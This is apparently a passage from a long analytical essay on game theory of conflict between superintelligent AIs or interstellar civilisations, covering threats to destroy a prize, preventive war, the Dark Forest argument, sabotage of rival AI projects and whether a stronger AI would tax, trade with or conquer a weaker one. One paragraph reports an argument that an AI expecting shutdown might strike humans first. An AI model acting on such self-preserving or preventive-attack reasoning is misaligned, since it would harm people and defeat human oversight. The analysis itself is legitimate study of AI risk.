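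Finally, an attacker may want resources rather than security. Korhonen doubts that a civilisation able to travel between the stars would need to rob anyone, since it could find plenty of unused material. That is reasonable while most of the galaxy is empty, but an agent that wants every star would have a reason to attack a weaker party once it had taken the empty ones.

Korhonen accepts that some civilisations might become practically invulnerable to their neighbours. He cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than Earth. His assumption that some weapons always get through is much more plausible for two mature parties than for parties separated by a large technology gap.

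### Threatening to destroy the prize

A party that cannot hurt its rival may still be able to destroy some or all of the prize the rival wants. In the earlier example, A has a 98 per cent chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1, and each side loses 0.01 by fighting. If B would destroy a fraction k of the prize upon losing, A's fallback is 0.98(1 − k) − 0.01, while B's remains 0.01.

| Fraction B would destroy (k) | A's fallback | B's share in the bargaining range | B's share if they split the gains from peace equally |
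|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 1 to 3 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1 to 13 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1 to 52 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 to 91 per cent | 46 per cent |

The threat makes A willing to concede much more, but does not raise the least that B would accept. If A can make a final offer that B must accept or fight over, B still gets only 1 per cent. B benefits from the threat only if it can hold out for more.

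Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, studied a negotiation in which the parties take turns. At each turn, a party can destroy a small part of the set of possible outcomes and propose a division of what remains. Each does best to remove outcomes that its rival especially likes. For a prize that both parties value in proportion to their share of it, their result implies that B's share is

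δ_B/(δ_A + δ_B),

where δ_A and δ_B measure how much each side can destroy in one turn. If B can destroy half as much as A, it gets a third of the prize, even if it would almost certainly lose a war.

With full information, the parties agree immediately and destroy nothing. Dasgupta and Maskin expect some destruction if each side is unsure what the other can do, because each may learn the other's abilities only by seeing them used. Their model also assumes that B can keep taking turns, but a stronger party might destroy B's weapons before or after B's first turn.

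*Strategic bargaining with destructive power* (Manzini, 1999) models a case where only one side can permanently damage the prize. The model has an ordinary bargaining outcome, but also a "harming" equilibrium in which the damage becomes part of the bargaining. The outcome therefore depends on how each side expects the other to respond, as well as on the power to destroy.

B's threat to ruin the prize is most credible when B would lose everything in defeat anyway. If A offers to let B survive on a small share, B has a reason not to carry out the threat. An AI built to protect a planet's inhabitants would also find it hard to convince anyone that it would kill them. B could have an automatic system carry out the destruction, but A might disable the system or not believe it exists.

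The prize also has to be something that B can destroy. B could wreck its own machinery, but A might rebuild it in decades and would still have the star. Destroying a Sun-like star by scattering its matter would take roughly as much energy as the star gives off in tens of millions of years. B would have a better threat if A wanted B's knowledge, art or the minds B contained, since B could erase these quickly and A might be unable to replace them.

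### Refusing to give in

A stronger party may refuse to yield even to a threat it believes. Suppose A would lose two stars by giving in to B, and B can destroy ten. If A considers only this case, it should give in whenever it thinks B is more than 20 per cent likely to carry out the threat. But A may have twenty weaker neighbours, and if all of them copy B, A would lose forty stars by always giving in. If A always refuses and its neighbours know this, most of them have no reason to make the threat. A then loses less by refusing, as long as fewer than four of them threaten it anyway and carry out the threat.

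B can reason in the same way. It might commit in advance to carrying out its threat whatever A does, because A would otherwise have no reason to take the threat seriously. If B commits before it learns that A always refuses, which is likely when messages take decades, both may keep their commitments and lose.

Some decision theorists hope that agents could avoid such disasters by being updateless. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned the details of its situation, and keeps to it afterwards. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents with different starting beliefs may choose incompatible policies and may also disagree about what is fair. It finds no convincing argument that most superintelligences would agree closely enough to coordinate.

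This disagreement also matters for ordinary deterrence. A might refuse all demands for payment but still respect B's promise to retaliate only if attacked, since B would be asking only to be left alone. Demands for payment and defensive threats are easy to tell apart when each side accepts what the other owns. But if both claim the same star, each may think that it is defending its property and that the other is making an unjustified threat.

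A could try to make threats less harmful, instead of refusing them, by adopting a surrogate goal. It might redesign itself to care very slightly more about preventing some harmless event than about keeping its stars, and then respond to threats of that event exactly as it would have responded to threats against the stars. Threatening the harmless event would work equally well for B, but carrying out the threat would destroy nothing that A originally valued. B would need to understand A well enough to believe it has the new goal, which is difficult when A is much more advanced.

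### Weapons of galactic reach

A single weapon that could destroy a galaxy would let even a very poor party threaten a very rich one. Stone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists several possibilities, including vacuum decay, self-replicating spacecraft that seek out civilisations, and strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone is not certain that any of them is both possible and capable of ending a galactic civilisation, but guesses that the list covers less than half of the real dangers.

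A weapon that triggers vacuum decay could deter an attack even if it probably would not work. If the neighbour would gain one star by attacking but might lose all 300 of its own, it should hold back when the chance of that loss is above about one in 300. The threat would be most credible from a party that was about to lose everything, because vacuum decay would also destroy whoever used it.

However, the stronger party probably understands physics better, so it may know that the weapon is impossible while the weaker party still believes in it. If neither side is sure whether the weapon is possible, any weak party could claim to have one. A stronger party that gave in to every claim with a one-in-300 chance of being true would soon be making concessions to all its neighbours, so it has a particularly good reason to refuse.

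Stone suggests that civilisations facing these dangers might come to deter each other. One reader of the essay replied that technologically mature civilisations would have similar knowledge, could prevent such attacks within their own territory and could rebuild from distant backups. Stone answered that backups would not help against something that spreads by itself. The reader's argument seems strongest for self-replicating spacecraft, which a watchful civilisation could destroy before they multiplied.

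Some probes might permanently escape even vacuum decay. Another reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* noted that probes could already be flying away in many directions at close to the speed of light. But a stronger party that still kept most of its stars in one galaxy would lose nearly everything it owned.

Deterrence with these weapons would also become more dangerous as more parties acquired them. Suppose a thousand civilisations each had one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of setting it off, by mistake or on purpose. Over 100,000 years, the chance of at least one use would be about 63 per cent. A stronger party could therefore have a reason to disarm its weaker neighbours even if it wanted none of their resources and believed that none of them meant it harm.

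## Striking first when power shifts or others may be watching

A party that wants nothing its neighbour owns may still attack because of what the neighbour could do later. An attack is preventive if the attacker expects the other side to grow stronger, and pre-emptive if the attacker thinks the other side is about to attack. A US bombing of the Soviet Union in 1946, before the Soviets had nuclear weapons, would have been preventive.

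### A promise the rising party cannot make

Suppose two parties divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and one of them is losing its advantage. If the declining party attacks now, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning the prize in both periods, but it loses 0.2 in the war, so attacking is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6. By the second period, the rising party will be strong enough to get 0.7 by fighting. It can offer the declining party the whole prize now, but only 0.3 later, because it would rather fight than accept less than 0.7. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.3, so the declining party attacks.

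Both sides would have preferred a deal to war. If the rising party also loses 0.2 by fighting, a war it has a 10 per cent chance of winning is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0 to it. It would be better off giving its rival 1 now and 0.65 later, and keeping 0.35. But once the second period arrived, it could get 0.7 by fighting, so it would break the deal. The declining party knows this, so the two have a commitment problem.

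Powell gives a general condition for this kind of war:

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining parties can each get by fighting, t is the current period, and B is the total value they can divide from now on. δ is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps if it comes one period later. The left side measures how quickly power is shifting, and the right side is what the parties save by not fighting. In the example, with δ equal to 1, what the rising party can get by fighting goes from 0 to 0.7, while peace saves only 2 − (0 + 1.6) = 0.4. If the rising party could get less than 0.4 by fighting later, there would be a deal that both sides could trust.

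When the game goes on forever and both parties are very patient, the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising party's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that a war destroys. If a war would destroy 20 per cent, the rising party's chance must increase by more than 25 percentage points to cause an attack. If it would destroy only 2 per cent, an increase of just over two points is enough. A one-sided war probably does little damage, so when the technology gap is large, even a small expected change in power can cause an attack.

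Better information does not remove this cause of war. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which did not know how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As Britain learned more, it became confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give, and so it went to war. Two superintelligences could understand each other perfectly and still have this problem, unless they had some way to bind their future selves.

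Powell also describes power shifting between factions inside one state. Because the factions cannot make binding promises to each other, they may fight a foreign war that a unified state would have avoided. A civilisation spread across a galaxy might have the same weakness.

### Either side may be in decline

The stronger party loses its advantage if the weaker one catches up, as it will if both approach technological maturity. The weaker party's position gets worse if the stronger one pulls further ahead. The table compares these two cases, again with a prize of 1 in each period and a war that reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.2. The second case assumes that the weaker party could get nothing by fighting after the first period.

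| Declining party | Its chance of winning now | Periods at stake | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.9 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Weaker | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Weaker | 0.3 | 10 | 2.8 | 1 |

With only two periods at stake, the rising party can satisfy a declining weaker party by giving it enough in the first period. This stops working when many periods are at stake, because winning now would also secure every later period. Even with a 1 per cent chance of winning, the weaker party would gain more by attacking than by accepting the best possible offer once more than 120 periods were at stake. A superintelligence planning for billions of years might therefore launch an attack that looks hopeless. It has much less reason to do so if it will still be able to flee or retaliate later.

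Distance forces a preventive attacker to decide early. In the opening case, the neighbour's ships would arrive about 84 years after the light that prompted the attack left the first AI. If the first AI's industry doubled every ten years, that industry would be about 350 times larger when the ships arrived. The neighbour must therefore attack while the first AI still looks harmless or risk arriving too late.

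### The advantage of moving first

Power can also shift depending on who attacks first. In another of Powell's models, a party wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if its rival does. Negotiating gives the rival the chance to strike first, which Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) note is equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, no division of the prize can prevent an attack when 2f(1 − d) > d.

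Imagine two young civilisations of equal ability, forty light years apart, each with all its lasers around one star. Light-speed beams give no warning, so suppose that whichever side fires first has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Attacking rather than being attacked then raises a side's chance of winning by 80 percentage points, and each side prefers attacking to any peaceful division unless a war would destroy at least 44 per cent of the prize.

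Dispersed and hidden forces greatly reduce this danger, because a surprise attack then gains little. They do less to reduce the motive to attack before a rival grows stronger. A declining party may still want to fight even if its rival could never surprise it, and may want to fight sooner if it sees the rival building forces that would survive an attack.

### Attacking out of fear

In a Hobbesian trap, each side attacks because it fears the other will, even though both would prefer peace. The name comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Suppose each side has the following payoffs.

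| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 10 | 0 |
| Attack | 8 | 4 |

Peace is best for both if each trusts the other, but a party should attack if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is more than one-third. If the rival is equally likely to attack or keep the peace, keeping the peace is worth 5 on average and attacking is worth 6. Game theorists therefore call attacking the risk-dominant strategy.

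Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that contact between civilisations could create such a trap:

1. The meaning of a statement comes from its use in a context.
2. Learning an unknown language therefore requires interaction, in which each side can connect the other's words to what it does.
3. Signals between stars arrive without that context, and replies take too long for useful interaction.
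4. The two civilisations therefore cannot communicate meaningfully, so neither can reassure the other.
5. Without reassurance, fear may push both towards the risk-dominant strategy, which could destroy them both.

They conclude that people underestimate the danger contact poses to human survival, and that even knowing another civilisation's location could be harmful. According to Dam, they borrowed the game from the Cold War and said it might be premature to conclude that humans should strike first.

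The third step is doubtful for superintelligences, which can wait centuries for a reply. A superintelligence could also send a probe carrying a copy of itself to learn the other's language on arrival. But a shared language would not be enough to prevent an attack. The declining party in Powell's example understands its rival's promise but attacks because the rival could not keep it.

Another weakness is that the trap requires both sides to be vulnerable. Suppose an attack by the weaker party would reduce the stronger's payoff only from 10 to 9, while attacking would give the stronger 8 whatever the weaker does. The stronger then does best to keep the peace even if it is sure the weaker will attack. The weaker party knows this, so it need not worry that the stronger will attack out of fear of an immediate strike. The stronger might still attack because it wants the weaker's resources or expects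 the weaker to catch up.

### The Dark Forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) imagines a universe in which civilisations hide, and destroy any other they detect. In *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), Changkun Ou restates the idea as a formal argument. With the novel's own two axioms, and a last premise that the conclusion also needs, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Every civilisation wants above all to survive.
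2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe does not.
3. No authority can enforce agreements between civilisations or punish those that break them.
4. A civilisation cannot reliably tell whether another is benign or hostile. It also cannot tell what the other believes about it, which the novel calls a chain of suspicion.
5. A primitive civilisation may suddenly advance and overtake an older one, in what the novel calls a technological explosion.
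6. A strike is likely to succeed, uses few resources and will not lead anyone else to punish the attacker.

A civilisation that accepts all six should strike as soon as it finds another.

The fifth premise, that a weaker civilisation might suddenly overtake a stronger one, explains why weakness offers no protection. This is Powell's commitment problem, since the weaker civilisation cannot credibly promise to remain harmless once it is stronger. Without this premise, the stronger civilisation could leave the weaker one alone and attack later if it became dangerous. The premise is more plausible for a young superintelligence than for one that has reached technological maturity.

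Dam summarises a 2024 model by Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy that applies this reasoning to unequal parties. In the model, a strong civilisation may attack if it expects another to surpass it and is unsure what the other intends. Thinking harder about each other's beliefs makes the trap worse, according to the title of their paper. However, the model assumes that everyone knows where everyone else is, that attacks arrive instantly and that a weaker target is always completely destroyed. These assumptions all favour attacking, and none of them fits a conflict between civilisations around distant stars.

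The sixth premise is the weakest because of the surviving weapons and witnesses Korhonen describes. Ou's own work includes a proof that an attacker's payoff falls as more third parties can see its strike.

Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that the presence of other civilisations favours peace. If humans found a civilisation nearby, they should suspect that there are many more they have not found, because such a close neighbour would be unlikely if civilisations were rare. Korhonen's example has a million civilisations in the galaxy, typically 200 light years apart. If the typical distance were forty light years, there would be about 5³ = 125 times as many. Jebari and Asker take such crowding as evidence that something keeps civilisations from attacking one another. Neither side needs to strike first if both expect such restraint.

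A single neighbour is weak evidence about a whole galaxy. Jebari and Asker also leave open what keeps civilisations from attacking, and a weaker party's safety depends on the answer. If civilisations hold back because they fear retaliation from their victims, a party too weak to retaliate isn't protected. Such a party may be quite safe if witnesses punish attackers and this is what deters them. Civilisations might also have failed to notice one another, in which case the first to be noticed could be in danger.

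### Would settling space cause such wars?

The philosopher Phil Torres thinks that humans could create their own Dark Forest by settling space. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres concludes that human annihilation could become more likely in a colonised universe. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs the longer argument. Hobbes held that people need a powerful state, a Leviathan, to keep them from fighting over resources, safety and reputation. Torres argues that no institution could play this role among the stars, for three reasons:

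- Settlers would evolve or redesign themselves into different species, which might no longer understand one another's feelings or aims.
- The distances would be too great for common institutions, or even for regular communication.
- New weapons might destroy whole worlds or galaxies, and deterrence would be hard to maintain between species that barely understood each other.

Torres does not expect democracy or trade to keep the peace either, because the colonies might not be democracies and might have no reason to trade. Torres recommends delaying settlement for as long as possible.

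Philosophical Disquisitions replies that isolation may make war less likely, since colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. The post also warns that taking every remote danger seriously leads to pre-emptive attacks. This criticism also applies to the Dark Forest argument, because a civilisation that attacks every possible future threat will attack many neighbours that would never have harmed it.

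The astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that a defender around its own star would have an overwhelming advantage in information, supplies and the ability to concentrate its forces. It could also destroy everything worth stealing except the star. Like Korhonen, Ćirković thinks an attacker could use unclaimed resources instead, since billions of stars would be undefended even in a mostly settled galaxy.

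Ćirković also doubts that anyone could build a weapon that destroys galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, more than 3,000 Suns would release if their entire mass became energy. The process would take tens or hundreds of millions of years, so the defenders would have plenty of time to respond. This objection does not cover self-replicating spacecraft or vacuum decay, because the attacker would not have to supply all that energy. Ćirković dismisses vacuum decay as pure speculation.

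If Torres were right about the weapons and the motives, staying at home would not help, because some other civilisation would eventually settle space and Earth would be an easy target for it. Ćirković also expects minds that no longer depend on biology to lose the aggression that evolution gave humans. But Powell's declining party attacks without any such aggression, so calmer minds alone would not rule out a preventive war.

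The abundance of empty stars removes only one motive for war, competition for territory. A civilisation that fears being overtaken could still attack, however many stars were available. More importantly, Ćirković makes an exception to the defender's advantage for a "huge technological imbalance", which he thinks is possible between humans and an alien civilisation but highly unlikely between two groups of human descendants. His reply is therefore most convincing when the parties are nearly equal, and much less so when a weak civilisation meets a much older one.

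### When an unobserved agent may act

To use Korhonen's formula, an attacker must estimate the chance that a witness will punish it. Dam instead asks how sure an agent must be that no unseen party will interfere before it can rely on what it knows about its rival.

In Dam's model, an agent that wants to survive for as long as possible has located another nearby and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The first agent may know everything about the one it has located, but it cannot know that it has found every other agent. An unobserved agent might also act, which Dam defines as attacking the first agent, helping it or striking the located one.

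Time passes in steps, with a first step and then n later ones. A course of action is worth the expected number of steps that the agent is still alive to begin. Suppose one course is better than another by m when no unobserved agent acts, and let a be the agent's chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks or helps it. Whatever else the agent believes, the first course remains better as long as the probability that an unobserved agent acts is no more than

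m/(m + a(n − 1)).

The term a(n − 1) is the most the other course could gain from unobserved agents. In the worst case for the first course, the unobserved agents destroy the located agent immediately, and they attack the deciding agent if it took the first course but protect it if it took the other. If w is the probability that any unobserved agent acts, the first course's expected advantage is greater than (1 − w)m − wa(n − 1). This expression is zero at the threshold.

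In Dam's main example, a known aggressor attacks in every later step and has a 99 per cent chance of killing the agent each time. A first strike by the agent has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the aggressor. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it. If no unobserved agent acts, its chances of survival with two later steps are as follows.

| | Start of step 1 | Start of step 2 | Start of step 3 | Expected steps |
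|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.63 |
| Do neither | 1 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.91 |

Striking is better by m = 0.722, and a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.722/1.622 = 0.445. Even against an enemy that is certain to attack, the case for striking is secure only if the chance that an unobserved agent acts is at most 44.5 per cent.

| Later steps | Threshold if unobserved agents may also help | Threshold if they never help |
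|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls so far over 200 steps because a powerful, unseen helper could protect the agent from dangers other than the aggressor. The agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying in every step even without enemies, so killing the aggressor gains it only about seven steps. A helper that removed those other dangers could gain it up to 179 steps. If nobody would help, the threshold stays close to one half however far ahead the agent plans. A civilisation with little chance of dying from other causes would also have less to gain from a helper.

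The thresholds assume that an unobserved agent may be close enough to reply in the first later step. If no unobserved agent could reply before the third, the threshold for six later steps would rise from 0.398 to 0.525, and if none could reply before the fifth, it would rise to 0.768. Two isolated civilisations therefore have less to fear from observers for many years, but neither can be certain that the pair is isolated.

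The theorem does not show that restraint is safer. Dam says the results recommend no course, and the same kind of limit applies to peaceful choices. For example, collaborating with a completely reliable partner has a threshold of 0.459 over sixty later steps. A probability above the threshold means only that some belief with that probability would favour another course, not that striking is a mistake. That belief may be a strange one in which unseen agents reward exactly what the agent did not do.

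Dam does not estimate how likely an unobserved agent is to act. The theorem also does not cover an agent that knows every other course of action would destroy it, and measures only survival time. An agent that mainly wants more stars might accept a shorter expected life to get them.

Unobserved agents can make striking safer than doing nothing. In another of Dam's examples, a powerful hidden attacker has one shot, with a 99 per cent chance of killing its target. If the agent does nothing, this attacker uses the shot on it. If the agent strikes its neighbour, a much weaker hidden attacker notices and attacks the agent first, with a 10 per cent chance of killing it. Because the agent may already be dead, the powerful attacker expects slightly less from attacking it and uses its shot elsewhere. On average, the agent begins 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

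The example depends on fairly exact numbers, because the powerful attacker's other target must be worth slightly less than the agent but slightly more than an agent that may be dead. Still, it proves that hidden observers do not always make peace more likely.

### Preventive attacks between AI projects

Two countries racing to build superintelligence could have the same commitment problem. If one country expects its rival's AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage, it may attack before the AI is ready. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think such an attack is particularly plausible if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. The declining country is the one that is behind, as in the later rows of the table for Powell's example, but it may have nuclear weapons and a much better than 30 per cent chance of stopping its rival.

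In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this motive to keep the peace. A state that is behind would sabotage a leader's project before it produced a decisive lead. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to try for such a lead. Sabotage has an advantage over ordinary preventive war because the attacker only has to delay one project, not conquer its rival.

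The saboteur has to know when to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that existing measures are imprecise. A country could miss a dangerous project or attack one that was years from success. It could also find a project and fail to stop it; experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough.

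Bombing data centres would be more likely to do damage, but also far more dangerous. The leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over work that looks harmless, and note that many politicians still think of superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

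Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs a red line, a level of progress that everyone agrees will trigger an attack. AI usually improves in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. If the line is set too early, countries will attack ordinary research, and if it is set too late, the leader may already be able to defend itself. A leader could also stay just below the line in public while doing the decisive work in secret.

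A mistaken fear of being overtaken could still cause a war. Rendall and colleagues report arguments that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and that spying might quickly erase any lead. But they warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis. They see a similar danger between humans and an AI that is still too weak to win. Humans might fear that the AI will soon escape their control, and the AI might expect humans to shut it down, so both might have reason to act first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

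### A shared disaster that deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies races in which both countries suffer if either one's AI escapes control. A country in such a race cannot avoid disaster by holding back, as it could under mutual assured destruction.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that two countries are each ready to deploy an AI. The first to deploy has a 50 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10 and a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each country loses 100. It also loses 1 by deploying. A country that deploys first can expect 5 − 50 − 1 = −46. If it waits, its rival deploys, and it can expect −50. It therefore deploys, although it expects a terrible result and both countries would be far better off if neither did.

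If the disaster were ten times worse, the payoffs would be −496 and −500, and deploying would still be better by 4, because the loss from the disaster is in both payoffs and cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect a loss. The region grows as the possible disaster gets worse, because more deployments have a negative expected payoff while the incentive to go first stays the same. Tan also expects smaller accidents to fail as warnings, since they don't reduce the reward for winning.

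Two changes can remove the region. A government could make whoever deploys liable for the damage, so that it no longer cancels out. In Tan's model, this liability has to equal the total damage the disaster does to both players. The players could also agree to share the prize. In the simplified example, a country has no reason to deploy first if the loser gets 40 per cent of any winnings. But the loser would need to believe that a winner with overwhelming power would keep its promise, which is the same problem Powell describes.

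Tan contrasts these results with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries can reach a stable agreement to develop AI safely if the harm from a possible disaster would outweigh the gain from moving first. That model describes a choice made before the race, when each side's restraint can affect the other's, while Tan's describes a race already under way, in which each player expects its rival to keep going.

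The choice depends on whether waiting makes a disaster less likely. In the example, suppose a country that waits lets its rival work more carefully, so that the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 45 per cent. Waiting is then worth −45 and deploying −46, so the country should wait. A larger possible disaster would now make waiting even more attractive. Tan's cancellation is therefore exact only if the risk is the same whoever deploys and however much pressure they are under. That is a strong assumption about AI, because a hurried project is probably more dangerous than a careful one.

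The result also assumes that both players would suffer. If one civilisation lived on a single planet and its rival had settled a thousand stars, a disaster on that planet could destroy the first while barely harming the second. The larger civilisation would then have even less reason to be careful.

### Who can strike back

The cases differ in what the first mover knows and what it risks.

| Case | Who moves first | What it knows | Possible retaliation |
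|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker party is catching up | Stronger party | Roughly how fast its lead is shrinking | Little at first, more as the gap closes |
| Weaker party is falling behind | Weaker party | That it will soon be unable to fight | Almost certain if the attack fails |
| Hobbesian trap | Either party | That the other exists, but not what it intends | Likely if any of the other's forces survive |
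| Dark Forest | Whichever detects the other first | Where the other is, but not who is watching | From surviving weapons or witnesses |
| Sabotage of an AI project | Country that is behind | An uncertain estimate of its rival's progress | Possible, including with nuclear weapons |
| Suicide region | Whichever deploys first | That a disaster would harm both | Irrelevant, since waiting does not prevent the disaster |

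The party with the most reason to attack is a stronger one that expects a nearby rival to catch up, because it would probably win and the rival cannot yet do it much harm. But it also does not have to fear an immediate attack, so it can keep watching, and it may be able to destroy the rival's launchers or limit its research instead of destroying the rival. Watching and limiting a rival is much easier within one solar system, where orders take minutes or hours to arrive, than across forty light years. At that distance, the stronger party sees the rival as it was forty years ago and its attack takes more than forty years to arrive, so the rival has grown for more than eighty years beyond what was observed by the time the attack reaches it.

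## Whether the stronger gains by sparing the weaker

Suppose the neighbour in the opening case holds 300 stars and has probes at every star the first AI could reach. It has destroyed every weapon that could hurt it, and it is too far ahead for the first AI ever to catch up. The neighbour could take the first AI's star and lose almost nothing. It might still hold back because it would earn more by trading with the first AI or taxing it, because other agents would treat it differently after an attack, or because it cared slightly whether the first AI survived.

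### Trade

Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Under the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, each side specialises in whatever it gives up least to make. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

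| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work if Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Both countries save time, however large the gap between them. If Freedonia became a million times faster at both jobs, the same swap would still save it one twenty-sixth of its work. But that saving would be 3.6 milliseconds, and Sylvania would spend 15 hours making the hot dogs it sent in return.

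The example leaves out that Freedonia could take Sylvania's land. Suppose the weaker AI can turn its star's energy into goods worth 1 a year to the stronger AI, whose own machines could turn the same energy into goods worth 1,000. Even if the weaker AI handed over everything it made, the stronger would give up 999 a year by sparing it. If conquest used up ten years of what the stronger AI could produce from the star, it would recover that in just over ten years.

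Whether the stronger AI gains by letting the weaker one keep its energy depends on absolute advantage, meaning which of them produces more from it. Comparative advantage determines which job the weaker AI should do if it keeps the energy. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who makes 100 cat videos a day with energy that an AI could use to make 50,000. Even a one-in-50,000 chance of seizing a day's energy is therefore worth one video to the AI on average. The AI would hold back only if it expected a failed attempt to lose it more in the long run. Comparative advantage therefore leads to trade if something else already protects the weaker party.

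Horses had no such protection when engines replaced them. They could still do some jobs, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, the number of horses has fallen by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890, and by 90 per cent in Europe.

The usual reply, that a superintelligence would hire others for routine work because its own time would be too valuable, may be true while it is short of machines. Later, it could build a simple machine for each routine job and give that machine the energy its trading partner had been using. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a capable enough AI stops trading with humans once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

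*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency. Each country in his model could refuse a bad deal and carry on alone. A party that can neither fight nor leave does not have that choice, so a conqueror could both take its land and force it to work. If the first AI's work were worth more than its star, the neighbour would have a reason to keep it alive, but not to pay it.

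### Taxing instead of taking everything

A ruler that plans to stay may gain by leaving its subjects enough to keep them productive. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this old argument about autocrats to a superintelligence that wants resources and cares nothing for humans. Suppose

- S is what the ruler gets in the first year by taking everything
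- s is what it gets in each later year, when its subjects have little reason to produce
- T is what it gets every year from a moderate tax
- δ is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps if it comes a year later.

Thompson assumes that S is greater than T and T is greater than s. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The ruler therefore does at least as well by taxing if

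δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 5 and s is 1, then δ must be at least 95/99, or about 0.96. A ruler that values next year's income at 96 per cent or more of this year's should tax. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate, because subjects who trust the limit would invest more and produce more for it to tax.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But a patient agent may still prefer resources now if it can use them to grow. If the neighbour's industry doubles every year, a tonne of material now becomes two tonnes of industry next year, so a tonne that arrives next year is worth only half as much. The neighbour's effective δ is then 0.5, and it should take everything. The incentive to take everything weakens once the neighbour has nothing left to expand into.

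The ruler must also expect to keep control. If it would otherwise value next year's income at 99 per cent of this year's, but has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its subjects to a rival, δ falls to about 0.94, which is already too low in this example.

Most importantly, the ruler must depend on what its subjects produce. Thompson's model assumes that income falls after the ruler takes everything, but the neighbour could replace the first AI with its own machines. If those machines would produce 1,000 a year, s is 1,000 instead of 1, and no value of δ makes taxation better than taking everything. A patient ruler would then have more reason to take the star than an impatient one, because it would give more weight to the later years of higher output.

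Thompson also considers a ruler that has only one chance to take anything. Its subjects can produce just enough to live on and refuse to make more unless the ruler pays in advance. This model draws on Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If trade is worth 10 to the ruler and ignoring its subjects is worth 6, it should pay in advance as long as the delay reduces the value of the goods by no more than 40 per cent. But the threat works only if there is little else to steal, and the first AI's star will keep shining even if the AI refuses to work.

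According to Thompson, a superintelligence that needed nothing from humans might have no reason to rob them, although its activities could still harm them. Humans might then offer it something in exchange for doing less damage, but it is doubtful that they would have anything a self-sufficient superintelligence wants. Even a self-sufficient superintelligence would have a reason to take humans' energy if it wanted more for its own machines.

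Even when all the conditions hold, the stronger agent may enslave the weaker one. Thompson accepts this and argues that a patient owner would provide food, education and health care where these increased output. The owner would have no reason to provide anything that didn't increase output.

### Settlement, property and precedent

Under Fearon's bargaining argument, the stronger party has little reason to settle here, because it would lose almost nothing in a war. Proposals for peace between humans and AI systems therefore focus on making peace more valuable.

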